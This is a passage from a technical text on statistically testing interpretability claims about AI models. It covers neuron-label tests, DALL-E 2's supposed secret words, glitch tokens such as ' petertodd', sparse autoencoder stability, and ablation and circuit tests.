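The concept induction study also used the Mann–Whitney test. Of the 64 neurons it examined, 32 were active on at least 80% of pictures of their concept. Of these 32, 29 passed the test at the 0.05 level, whereas only one or two would be expected to pass by chance. So most of these neurons probably respond more strongly to their concepts than to other pictures. But the "snowy mountain" neuron, which was active on 95% of snowy mountain pictures, was also active on 53% of the others. Its label describes something the neuron responds to, but would be a poor predictor of when it is active.

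Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate a margin of error that allows for the search. For the score that INVERT uses, the margin is

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ),

where K is the number of concepts searched, n is the number of pictures, ρ is the share of pictures that show the concept, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The table uses 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05.

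| Share of pictures with the concept | Margin, one concept | Margin, 1,473 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Searching 1,473 concepts instead of a single concept less than doubles the margin. The margin depends far more on how rare the concept is. A margin of 0.74 is useless when guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These are worst-case figures, so the real errors may be smaller, but only ten of the 10,000 pictures would show the rarer concept.

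Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on many random resamples of the pictures. They then report a set of possible labels for each neuron instead of a single best label, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one.

### Shuffling examples instead of labels

Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) searched every neuron-concept pair in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The data described emergency department visits, and the concepts were diagnosis codes. For each of four prediction tasks, they took the pair with the strongest and most exclusive link. After a Bonferroni correction, two of the four pairs were significant, including one that linked a neuron to birth defects.

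Their p-values came from a formula that treats the diagnoses as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because some codes are subdivisions of others. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the formula with a permutation test that shuffles the visits but keeps each visit's diagnoses together, so "shock" still accompanies "cardiogenic shock". They corrected for the search with the maximum statistic, and fewer than 1% of the neurons had a significant link.

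None of the diagnoses in the first study's four top pairs appeared among the second study's best pairs. The test may not explain this difference, because the second study also used a newer version of TabPFN and left out rare diagnoses.

Shuffling the visits breaks every link between neurons and diagnoses, so the null hypothesis is that they have no connection. If we did the same with passages of text, "long passages" would be significant for nearly every latent. Re-pairing the labels leaves all these links in place and tests whether the claimed ones are stronger than the others. Shuffling the passages is the better way to test whether a latent carries any information about bridges, while re-pairing is the better way to test whether a list of labels belongs to these latents in particular.

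### Repeating the test on an untrained network

Neither kind of shuffling shows that training produced the link. In an untrained model, Heap and colleagues found a latent that fires on "trainers". It would score high for the label "the word *trainers*" and low for most others, so a list of such latents would easily pass the re-pairing test. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test on a network with random weights.

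*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the full analysis on random networks. That includes labelling, so the researcher has to label the random network's latents from scratch, by the same method, and score the new labels on fresh text. Reusing the trained model's labels would make the comparison worthless, because an SAE trained on the random network has different latents. The old labels would fail on them, and the trained model would look better regardless of what it had learned.

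The p-values won't help much in comparing the two networks, because both may reach the minimum of 0.0001. A better measure is the margin by which the claimed pairs outscore the others, which was 0.20 in the four-latent example. But this margin could be larger in a random network full of easily labelled single-word latents than in a trained network with subtler ones, even if the trained network had learned a great deal.

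The researcher can deal with this by choosing test passages that fit the label without using the obvious word, such as passages about viaducts for a "bridges" latent. Lin and colleagues did something similar in one of their models. Their written descriptions contained the label, so the neurons they found might have been responding only to a word such as "angry". They replaced each emotion word with a synonym that shared no tokens with it, such as "furious" for "angry", and selected the neurons again. The new sets overlapped with the original ones by 0.52 to 0.53 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for mismatched emotions. In a network with random weights, "angry" and "furious" are unrelated lists of numbers, so we would have little reason to expect such an overlap.

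## Testing made-up words and rare tokens

The re-pairing test also works for strings of text, with a string in place of each latent. The best-known claim about strings comes from *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022), which reported that in DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022, the nonsense phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seems to mean "birds" and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes means "bugs".

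### Gibberish subtitles

When asked for a picture containing text, DALL-E 2 often produced gibberish. Daras and Dimakis asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the gibberish from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" gave pictures of vegetables. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that disturb their vegetables. Repeating the experiment produced another phrase, which gave bugs. A picture of two whales talking about food contained the text "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which gave seafood.

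They reported that the bug phrase gave bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird phrase was much more reliable, though in some artistic styles it gave flying insects instead. Other gibberish gave unrelated pictures, and they had to experiment a lot to find more reliable phrases, including selecting which parts of the text to try. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news summary, notes that the paper has only a handful of numbers and doesn't specify how many attempts the bird result is based on.

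Copying the text also involved some choice, because the letters were often distorted. The paper describes its reading of the whales' subtitle as "something close to that", and a web page by Daras and Dimakis gives the shorter "Wa ch zod rea". Trying several readings of the same picture gives several chances of a match.

### Hilton's counter-tests

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, Hilton added a few ordinary words to the phrase that supposedly meant bugs. When he added "3D render", DALL-E 2 produced images of things from the sea, and when he added "cartoons", it produced images of grandmothers.

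Hilton also repeated the whale experiment. According to *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* (Felton, 2022), the first few pictures had no readable text, so Hilton kept generating more until one read "Evve waeles", which Hilton took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Hilton thought Daras "got lucky" with the phrase that gave seafood, but found that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds every time and conceded that there was something to the claim.

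Daras answered that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. That may be true, but testing it requires deciding in advance which prompts are easy, because otherwise any prompt in which the phrase stops working can be called hard. Adding "3D render" to an ordinary word such as "beetles" would be a useful comparison. If that still gives beetles while the bug phrase with the same addition gives sea creatures, the phrase is not working like a word.

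Daras also argued that unpredictable behaviour is worth understanding even if it happens only one time in ten. This is a good reason to study the phrases, but it doesn't show that they have meanings.

### Every string gives a picture of something

Aaron Snoswell, a researcher writing in The Conversation, points out that DALL-E 2 always generated some kind of image, even if it couldn't interpret the prompt. It converted the prompt into a list of numbers, then made a picture to fit them. The same string always starts from the same tokens, so its pictures tend to resemble one another even if the string is nonsense. Bach (2022) made this argument in a Twitter thread and added that DALL-E 2 produced different "secret words" each time.

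In AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, the blogger typed in "wltlttf", a garbled paint colour name generated by an old neural network, and got a clear and recognisable set of pictures.

Clear, consistent pictures are no evidence that a string has a special meaning, because we should expect many random strings to produce them too. If people looking at the pictures might name any of 1,000 equally likely concepts, a random string has a one in 1,000 chance of producing pictures of birds, but it is certain to produce pictures of one of the 1,000 concepts. The birds are evidence of a connection only if someone had a reason to predict them.

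It helps to ask three separate questions about a string.

| Question | "Apoploe vesrreaitais" |
|---|---|
| Is the output stable across samples and contexts? | Mostly, though some styles give flying insects |
| Does it match a concept that someone predicted independently? | No, the original prompt was about vegetables |
| Do word parts or training text explain it? | Possibly, because it resembles Latin names for birds |

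Prediction is more successful for "Vicootes", which came from a prompt about vegetables and produced images of vegetables. But Daras and Dimakis also treated birds as a plausible topic for farmers discussing vegetables, and bugs, tractors or rain would have fitted just as well.

AI Weirdness tried the same method on other prompts. Three strings from a picture of marshmallows from the breakfast cereal Lucky Charms all produced mostly food, but a string from a chart of common mammals also produced food, along with grand architecture. If half of all gibberish strings produced food, three in a row would do so by chance one time in eight. The blogger guessed that the gibberish is not completely random, but did not claim that the tests were systematic.

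### Latin names for birds and fish

Snoswell notes that "Apoploe" resembles *Apodidae*, the Latin name for the swift family. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, adds *Ploceidae*, the weaver family. DALL-E 2 processed its prompts with a model called CLIP, and in CLIP's tokenizer "Apoploe" may share its first fragments with both family names. If so, the association with birds comes from those fragments, as in the "glaciorin" example.

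Millière's explanation is plausible, and is presented only as a possibility, but it could itself rest on a chance resemblance. There are more than 200 families of birds, so someone who already knows that a string produces images of birds has many names to compare it with. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelt words from other languages and found none.

Starting with the fragments and predicting the pictures is more convincing. ScienceAlert (2022), which republished Snoswell's article, includes a tweet by someone who did this. They took the names of two groups of fish, *Actinopterygii* and *Placodermi*, and made up the prompt "placoactin knunfidg". DALL-E 2 consistently produced fish. This is only one string, and the person who tweeted it doesn't mention in the tweet how many others they tried.

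Millière made up many more words, mostly by joining parts of words from several languages. For example, "uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds", and it produced pictures of birds. Millière did the same for nine other concepts, including rabbits, cliffs and firefighters, and showed sample pictures that were not hand-picked. To test this properly, a blind judge could match the nine sets of pictures to the nine concepts. There are 362,880 possible matchings, so getting all nine right would have a p-value of about 0.000003, provided that Millière had not dropped any words that failed.

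Some made-up words that worked in DALL-E 2 failed in DALL-E mini, a different image generator. "Farpapmaripterling", made from four words for "butterfly", gave butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. Made-up words for birds and lizards both gave houses. Millière suggests that the houses could count as another kind of success, because French-looking words might produce French-looking buildings. That may be what happened, but a test that accepts either birds or French architecture is easier to pass by chance than one that accepts only birds.

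Millière also found that the general look of a word can affect what the model produces. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village, and made-up Latin species names produced living things. This makes the famous bird phrase less surprising, because it looks a little like a species name. The relevant comparison is therefore with other Latin-looking gibberish, which may produce birds far more often than one time in 1,000.

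Snoswell doubts that word parts are the full explanation, partly because removing single letters from the gibberish changes the pictures in specific ways. But removing a letter can change how the tokenizer splits the word, so word parts might explain this too.

### A test with 12 strings

Suppose a researcher suspects that the gibberish in DALL-E 2's pictures reflects the prompts. They choose 12 unrelated concepts, such as birds, bread and bicycles, and ask for a picture with writing about each. They copy one string from each picture by a fixed rule, such as taking the largest piece of text. They then assign the concept "bread" to the string from the bread picture in advance, regardless of what DALL-E 2 draws when given that string as a prompt.

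Next, they generate ten new pictures from each string. A judge who hasn't seen the strings or the original prompts picks the closest of the 12 concepts for each set of ten. The test statistic is the number of strings for which the judge picks the preset concept.

If the strings have nothing to do with the prompts, each one matches with probability 1/12. The expected number of matches is

λ = 12 × 1/12 = 1.

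By the Poisson approximation that we used for English and Hindi, the probability of four or more matches is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019.

Three or more matches have a probability of about 0.08. Four matches would therefore be significant at the 0.05 level, but three would not.

A judge who answers "bread" for all 12 strings gets exactly one right under any pairing, so those answers can't spoil the test, just as a label that fits every unit can't.

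Suppose the judge may name three concepts for each string, and any of them can count as a match. This is like accepting birds, bugs or vegetables for the farmers. Each string then matches by chance with probability 3/12, which raises λ to 3 and the probability of four or more matches to about 0.35. The researcher would need seven matches to reach the 0.05 level.

| Matches | One concept per string (λ = 1) | Three concepts per string (λ = 3) |
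|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.35 |
| 7 or more | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

A significant result would still need an explanation. The text in DALL-E 2's pictures often contained misspelt versions of words from the prompt, such as "Commmals" for "common mammals" in the AI Weirdness test. If "waeles" produces pictures of whales, this is probably just because it resembles "whales". Before generating pictures from any strings, the researcher should therefore exclude those that resemble words in the prompts that produced them.

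### Choosing the 12 strings from 200

The calculation assumes the researcher chose the strings without knowing what they would produce. It doesn't apply if they collected 200 strings, 16 or 17 per concept, looked at all the pictures, and kept the best string for each.

Even if every string is meaningless, each has a 1/12 chance of matching. The probability that at least one of 17 strings matches is

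1 − (11/12)¹⁷ ≈ 0.77.

The researcher can therefore expect to find a matching string for about nine of the 12 concepts. If they publish only those 12 strings, a reader who applies the Poisson formula to nine matches gets a p-value of about one in a million.

To test whether such strings reflect the original prompt, the researcher needs new strings rather than new pictures from the same 12. A string that happens to give bread will probably give bread again, which would confirm that the output is stable. But the researcher chose the string because it gave bread, so the match still isn't evidence that the string reflects the original prompt.

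The researcher could also report all 200 strings. Chance alone should produce about 17 matches, so 40 matches would be strong evidence even though the other 160 strings did not match.

Daras and Dimakis were interested in strings that give consistent pictures. A researcher can keep only those strings without biasing the test, as long as whoever judges the consistency doesn't know the preset concepts. The result would then apply only to consistent strings.

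### Kiki and bouba

When people see a spiky shape and a round one, most call the spiky one "kiki" and the round one "bouba". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether image models make the same association. They made up the words by a fixed rule and chose the concepts in advance, so they couldn't pick striking strings after seeing the results.

The "sharp" words used only the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e, i and a. The "round" words used only the consonants b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o, u and a. Each word had three syllables, the last repeating the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". This gave 324 words of each kind.

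To score the made-up words, the researchers used CLIP's embeddings of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and ten such as "plump" to find the direction that best separated the two groups. They then measured how far each word lay towards the spiky end. A randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round one with probability 0.77. For pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the words, the probability was 0.74.

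The 648 words aren't independent evidence, because they use only 17 letters. If "x" had spiky associations by chance, it would raise the score of every word that contains it. A stricter test would compare the letters. There are 924 ways to divide 12 consonants into two groups of six, so if every sharp consonant scored higher than every round one, the p-value would be 1/924, or about 0.001. Alper and Averbuch-Elor report that both models separated the sharp letters from the round ones perfectly or almost perfectly, so the evidence still looks fairly good.

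They also showed people pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion and asked which word had produced which. People were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" but only 55% of the time for random pairs of made-up words. Both differences from the 50% expected by guessing were statistically significant, but anyone who had tested only the famous pair would have greatly overestimated the effect.

Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, tested the association in the opposite direction. They gave four models pictures of spiky and round shapes, including some from experiments with people, and measured which made-up syllables and words the models scored as likely labels. They found no conclusive evidence of the association and suggest that it may depend on the model and on how researchers test for it.

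Even a clear effect wouldn't establish what the models had learned. Alper and Averbuch-Elor say their results can't show whether the models learned associations with particular letters or something deeper about the sounds those letters represent. Some of their made-up words also resembled real English words, and the models produced pictures of the objects those real words name.

### The " petertodd" token

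Some odd-looking strings are single tokens, such as " petertodd" (with the leading space) in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In early 2023, two researchers noticed that GPT-3 often failed to repeat such strings. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other tokens led to insults, evasions or ominous remarks. People started calling all of these glitch tokens.

Tokens that a model has barely learned usually result from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers build the tokenizer first, by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's data can become a single token. They then train the model, often on different text. If the string hardly ever appears in that text, the model learns little about the token, and the token's embedding may stay close to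 its random starting values.

People later traced many of these strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a participant in a Reddit forum where users count upwards, one number per comment. The token " petertodd" almost certainly comes from the username of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. " Leilan" is a character in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*.

These sources explain why the tokens exist, but not everything that GPT-3 wrote about them. Many of its responses to " petertodd" mentioned Bitcoin or blockchains, as we would predict from the username, so GPT-3 probably learned that association. It also wrote ominous text about the token, which we would not predict from the username. Other glitch tokens produced ominous text too, so this may have little to do with " petertodd" in particular. The counting forum also doesn't explain why GPT-3 wrote "distribute".

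Explanations that people find after reading the responses are weaker evidence. GPT-3 often described " Leilan" as a moon goddess, although the game character is a fire dragon and warrior. The people investigating the token later found Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, and suggested that GPT-3 might have linked the name to the Mesopotamian goddess Ishtar. They could be right, but a long enough search would link many names to some goddess.

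The test with 12 strings would work here too. A researcher could take 12 glitch tokens from different sources, collect several responses to each, and ask a judge to match the responses to the sources without seeing the tokens. The researcher would have to identify the sources before reading the responses. Four correct matches would again have a p-value of about 0.019.

### Finding under-trained tokens

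Searching for strange responses by hand favours the most memorable tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) instead looked for tokens that a model had rarely or never seen in training. They first excluded tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that are only fragments of characters.

The main measure is the length of a token's input embedding, or its distance from zero. Many training methods shrink all the weights a little at every step. If a token appears in the training text, its embedding also receives other updates. If it never appears, its embedding only shrinks towards zero, or at least stays at its starting value, which is usually small.

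Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these the length is less informative. Land and Bartolo instead take some tokens known to be unused, average their embeddings to get u, and calculate how far each token's embedding e points away from that average:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

A distance near zero suggests that the token was also unused.

"Fishing for Magikarp" tests the 2% of tokens that look most under-trained, using prompts that ask the model to repeat them. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

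OLMo's training data are public, so the method could be checked against how often each token appeared in training. The measures closely tracked those counts. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 993 ranked most suspicious. Testing only that top 2% would therefore have found 92% of the confirmed under-trained tokens.

The results for different models also support the explanation that glitch tokens come from mismatched text.

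| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | The same data as the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

GPT-J and OLMo each use a tokenizer made for another model, and each has many more under-trained tokens than that model. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, where GPT-J's tokenizer came from.

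StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has public tokenizer data, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its tokens to single documents. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for Swiss German dialects, is in the vocabulary because of one file of solutions to a word game, so its presence there is no evidence that the model learned anything about Swiss German.

### The same letters as different tokens

Glitch tokens are still common in 2026. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in several recent models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

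Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. Most of the difference probably comes from the criterion. A model can fail to count the letters in a word it has seen millions of times, so Tang and colleagues' figure probably includes many tokens that are not under-trained.

One method for repairing glitch tokens also helps find where an association comes from. It replaces the token with smaller tokens that spell exactly the same text. For example, a model given the single glitch token "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", which consists of ordinary tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. It also gave the relevant answer when the glitch token was split into smaller tokens, which left the text unchanged.

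This method repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across ten models. Because Tang and colleagues searched many possible splits for each token, they used three separate sets of prompts to choose a split, confirm it, and measure the final result.

The same comparison could show which responses to " petertodd" come from the name and which come from the token. A researcher could give the model the name as a single token, then as several ordinary tokens that spell the same letters. If the references to Bitcoin appear both times, the model probably associates Bitcoin with the name. If the ominous text appears only with the single token, it probably comes from that token's poorly trained embedding.

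## Confirming an association with new data and interventions

English *horn* and Hindi *sīng* are cognates, but the more similar *cut* and *kāṭ-* are not. Pairs like these show why many linguists distrust lookalikes and search instead for sound correspondences that recur from word to word.

### Why linguists trust recurring correspondences

Thomason (1994), in *Hypothesis generation vs. hypothesis testing*, gives an example from ancient Greek and Armenian.

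| Meaning | Greek | Armenian |
|---|---|---|
| Two | *duo* | *erku* |
| Long | *dēr-* | *erkar* |
| Fear | *dei-* | *erkiwl* |

Greek *duo* and Armenian *erku* don't look alike, but Greek "d" corresponds to Armenian "erk" in all three rows because both come from "dw" in the ancestral language. Greek lost the "w", and Armenian turned the cluster into "rk". Thomason counts recurring correspondences between dissimilar sounds among the most convincing evidence of a relationship. Neither sound symbolism nor a linguist's willingness to hear a resemblance can explain them. They can also be tested, since other Armenian words that once had "dw" should show the same change.

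Some linguists, including Igartua (1996) in *Sobre el factor de la casualidad en la comparación lingüística*, conclude that only such correspondences can settle whether languages are related. Igartua argues this after examining Ringe's attempt to test the Nostratic hypothesis, which joins Indo-European to several other families. Ringe counted how many roots in an etymological dictionary occur in two groups of languages, in three, and so on, and compared the counts with a binomial curve. The Nostratic counts stayed close to the curve, as chance resemblances might, but the Indo-European counts did not. For example, 85 Indo-European roots occur in nine groups, where the curve predicts 0.5.

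Igartua objects that Ringe fitted each curve to the dictionary's own counts, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether any particular root is a coincidence. The calculation also places 1,411 of the 2,008 Indo-European roots (about 70%) within the range of chance, although nobody doubts that the family exists.

Baxter and Manaster Ramer agree with this criticism, and report that a probability course used Ringe's argument as an example of how not to do statistics. But they think linguists still need probability. Anyone who decides that a correspondence has enough examples to count as a sound law is making a judgement about chance, even without calculating anything.

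A small calculation supports them. Suppose two unrelated languages each have 50 equally common word beginnings. Any particular combination of beginnings then occurs in one word pair out of 2,500, or 0.2 times on average in a list of 500 meanings. By the Poisson formula, it occurs three or more times with probability

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.0011.

About three of the 2,500 combinations will recur three times by luck. A linguist who searches the list will find them, and they will look like sound laws. But each has only a 0.0011 chance of recurring three times again in 500 new meanings. Recurrence is strong evidence when it continues in words that were not used to find the correspondence.

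Even a regular correspondence doesn't prove common ancestry, because borrowed words often correspond regularly to their sources. Thomason therefore wants to see correspondences in grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, the inflections of the Tanzanian language Ma'a match those of the Bantu languages, but most of its basic vocabulary matches the unrelated Cushitic languages, so a linguist who looked at only its grammar or only its vocabulary would be misled.

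### Finding a label and testing it

Thomason's main distinction is between generating a hypothesis and testing it. The linguist Joseph Greenberg classified the languages of Africa, and later those of the Americas, by searching word lists from many languages at once for similar forms with similar meanings. Thomason considers this a good way to generate hypotheses, but not a way to test them. Specialists later confirmed many of Greenberg's African groupings by finding systematic correspondences, while others, such as Nilo-Saharan, remained in doubt. Sir William Jones, who linked Sanskrit with Greek and Latin in the eighteenth century, used the same kind of evidence to wrongly classify Malay as Semitic and Tibetan as Indo-European.

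When researchers label a unit by reading the passages that activate it, the label is a hypothesis and needs to be tested on separate passages. They usually get these by splitting the data before looking at any of it.

Suppose a researcher uses each of 1,000 latents to guess whether 100 film reviews are positive, and none of the latents is related to sentiment. The latents will be right about 50 times on average, but the best of them will typically be right about 66 times. On another 100 reviews, this latent will drop back to about 50, while a latent that tracks sentiment will keep most of its score.

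The passages used to search for a label must be independent of those used to test it. Passages from the same article share a subject and often whole phrases, so the researcher should split the data by article. The researcher should also use the test passages only once, because rewording a failed label and retrying it on the same passages makes them part of the search.

Historical linguists are mostly limited to the data they have, as Baxter and Manaster Ramer remark, but interpretability researchers can nearly always get more text.

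### A neuron with three meanings

Splitting one collection of text is not enough if the collection is unusual. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from BERT, an older language model. The paper examines "neurons" in BERT's last layer, meaning the individual numbers in its 768-number summary of a sentence.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different pattern in each source. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who found the label "meanings of songs" in half of the Quora questions and tested it on the other half would probably have confirmed it.

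To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected sets of ten sentences from four sources. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, others the sentences furthest along a random direction, and others random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
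|---|---|---|
| By a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| By a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

Neurons did far better than random sentences, but no better than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this is mainly because BERT gives similar numbers to sentences on similar subjects. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to share something, which depends on the collection they come from. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

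Some associations held in all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron, divided them into five groups, and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of the neuron–token pairs in a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, since five groups in random order would show a steady trend in all four sources about one time in 13 million.

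### Training the same autoencoder twice

SAEs add another source of variation because their training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small model Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, and called it shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

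Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Chance does not explain the matches, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space rarely have a similarity above 0.15. It is less clear whether anything is wrong with the latents that don't match. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words. The first latent's label may well be accurate even though the second SAE has nothing like it. But the unmatched latents are a reason to doubt that an SAE will produce a complete and unique list of a model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's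 dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated the exercise with 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. It counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. With more training, this unstable 10% fell to about 8% and levelled off.

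Removing a set of unstable latents also damaged the SAE's reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels for unstable latents more often described spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

However, the researchers found that unstable latents from different SAEs trained on GPT-2 together covered much the same part of the space, even though they differed one by one, so they weren't pure noise. Similarly, north and east can describe the same map as north-east and north-west, although no axis in one pair closely matches an axis in the other. The researchers also reproduced the effect with artificial data. Features with independent directions came back in nearly every training run, but when the researchers squeezed 20 features into two dimensions, a latent from that group recurred only about a quarter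 of the time.

Recurrence can't be the only standard for judging an SAE. An older design had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions explained less of the variance in GPT-2's activations (0.83, compared with 0.89 for the design in the main experiment).

The repeated runs also have to be independent. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to its success.

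### Ablation and activation patching

A label can stay accurate on new text, in new collections and across seeds even if the model doesn't use the unit. To test whether the model uses the unit, researchers intervene on the model while it runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or an average. If the model's answer changes, the component had some effect on it. Activation patching instead replaces the component's output with the output it produced on a different input. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The researcher also runs the model on a version that says 1901 instead of 1973. If copying one component's output from the 1901 run into the 1973 run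 makes the model more likely to answer "45", that component probably carries information about the starting year.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, explain why one kind of intervention isn't enough. Ablating a component may change the answer just by disrupting the model, which doesn't show that the component carried any specific information. Patching tests for a specific change, but it can succeed even when the model doesn't need the component, because other components do the same thing.

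They used both on Pythia-410M. Their prompts were mostly repeated Bs and Cs, and the balance between the two letters affected whether the model preferred "various" or "successful". They then searched for the attention heads responsible, which are the components that move information between tokens. For one ordering of the letters, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect, while ablating a random head from the same layer removed 2%.

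The search gave this head an advantage over random ones, and testing it on new prompts removes that advantage. Li and colleagues had chosen the head by comparing prompts with 50 and 150 Bs, and it still accounted for 83% of the effect on average with three other pairs of counts. In a more demanding test, they chose eight heads using only letter prompts with yes-or-no answers, then gave the model 16 written reports and asked whether more of them supported one state of affairs than another. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers. But heads chosen for one ordering of the letters sometimes failed badly on another.

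The result of an intervention also depends on what replaces the output it removes. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 attention heads that were supposed to explain a behaviour and replaced the output of all the others. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the model's margin in favour of the right answer fell from +1.13 to roughly −0.8, as if the 67 heads did nothing useful. Ordinary text may be a poor substitute for the experiment's unusual prompts. But being able to choose the replacement gives researchers the same kind of leeway as being able to adjust a match criterion.

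### Testing whole circuits

A circuit is a set of a model's components and connections that supposedly performs one task. Shi and colleagues wrote three strict tests for claims that a circuit performs its task.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit on its own should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
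- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter.

To estimate how much an unnecessary connection matters for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. They then tested whether removing each of the circuit's own connections caused a larger change, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

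They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, from models built to carry out a known program.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Working out who received something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
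| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed everything are the only ones from GPT-2. The two that passed something came from much smaller models.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Each test treats the circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so with few enough examples almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

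The circuits may still have some value despite these failures. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90% of the whole model. But about half of the connections in the circuit for choosing a later year were unnecessary, as were about 20% in the circuit for working out who received something.

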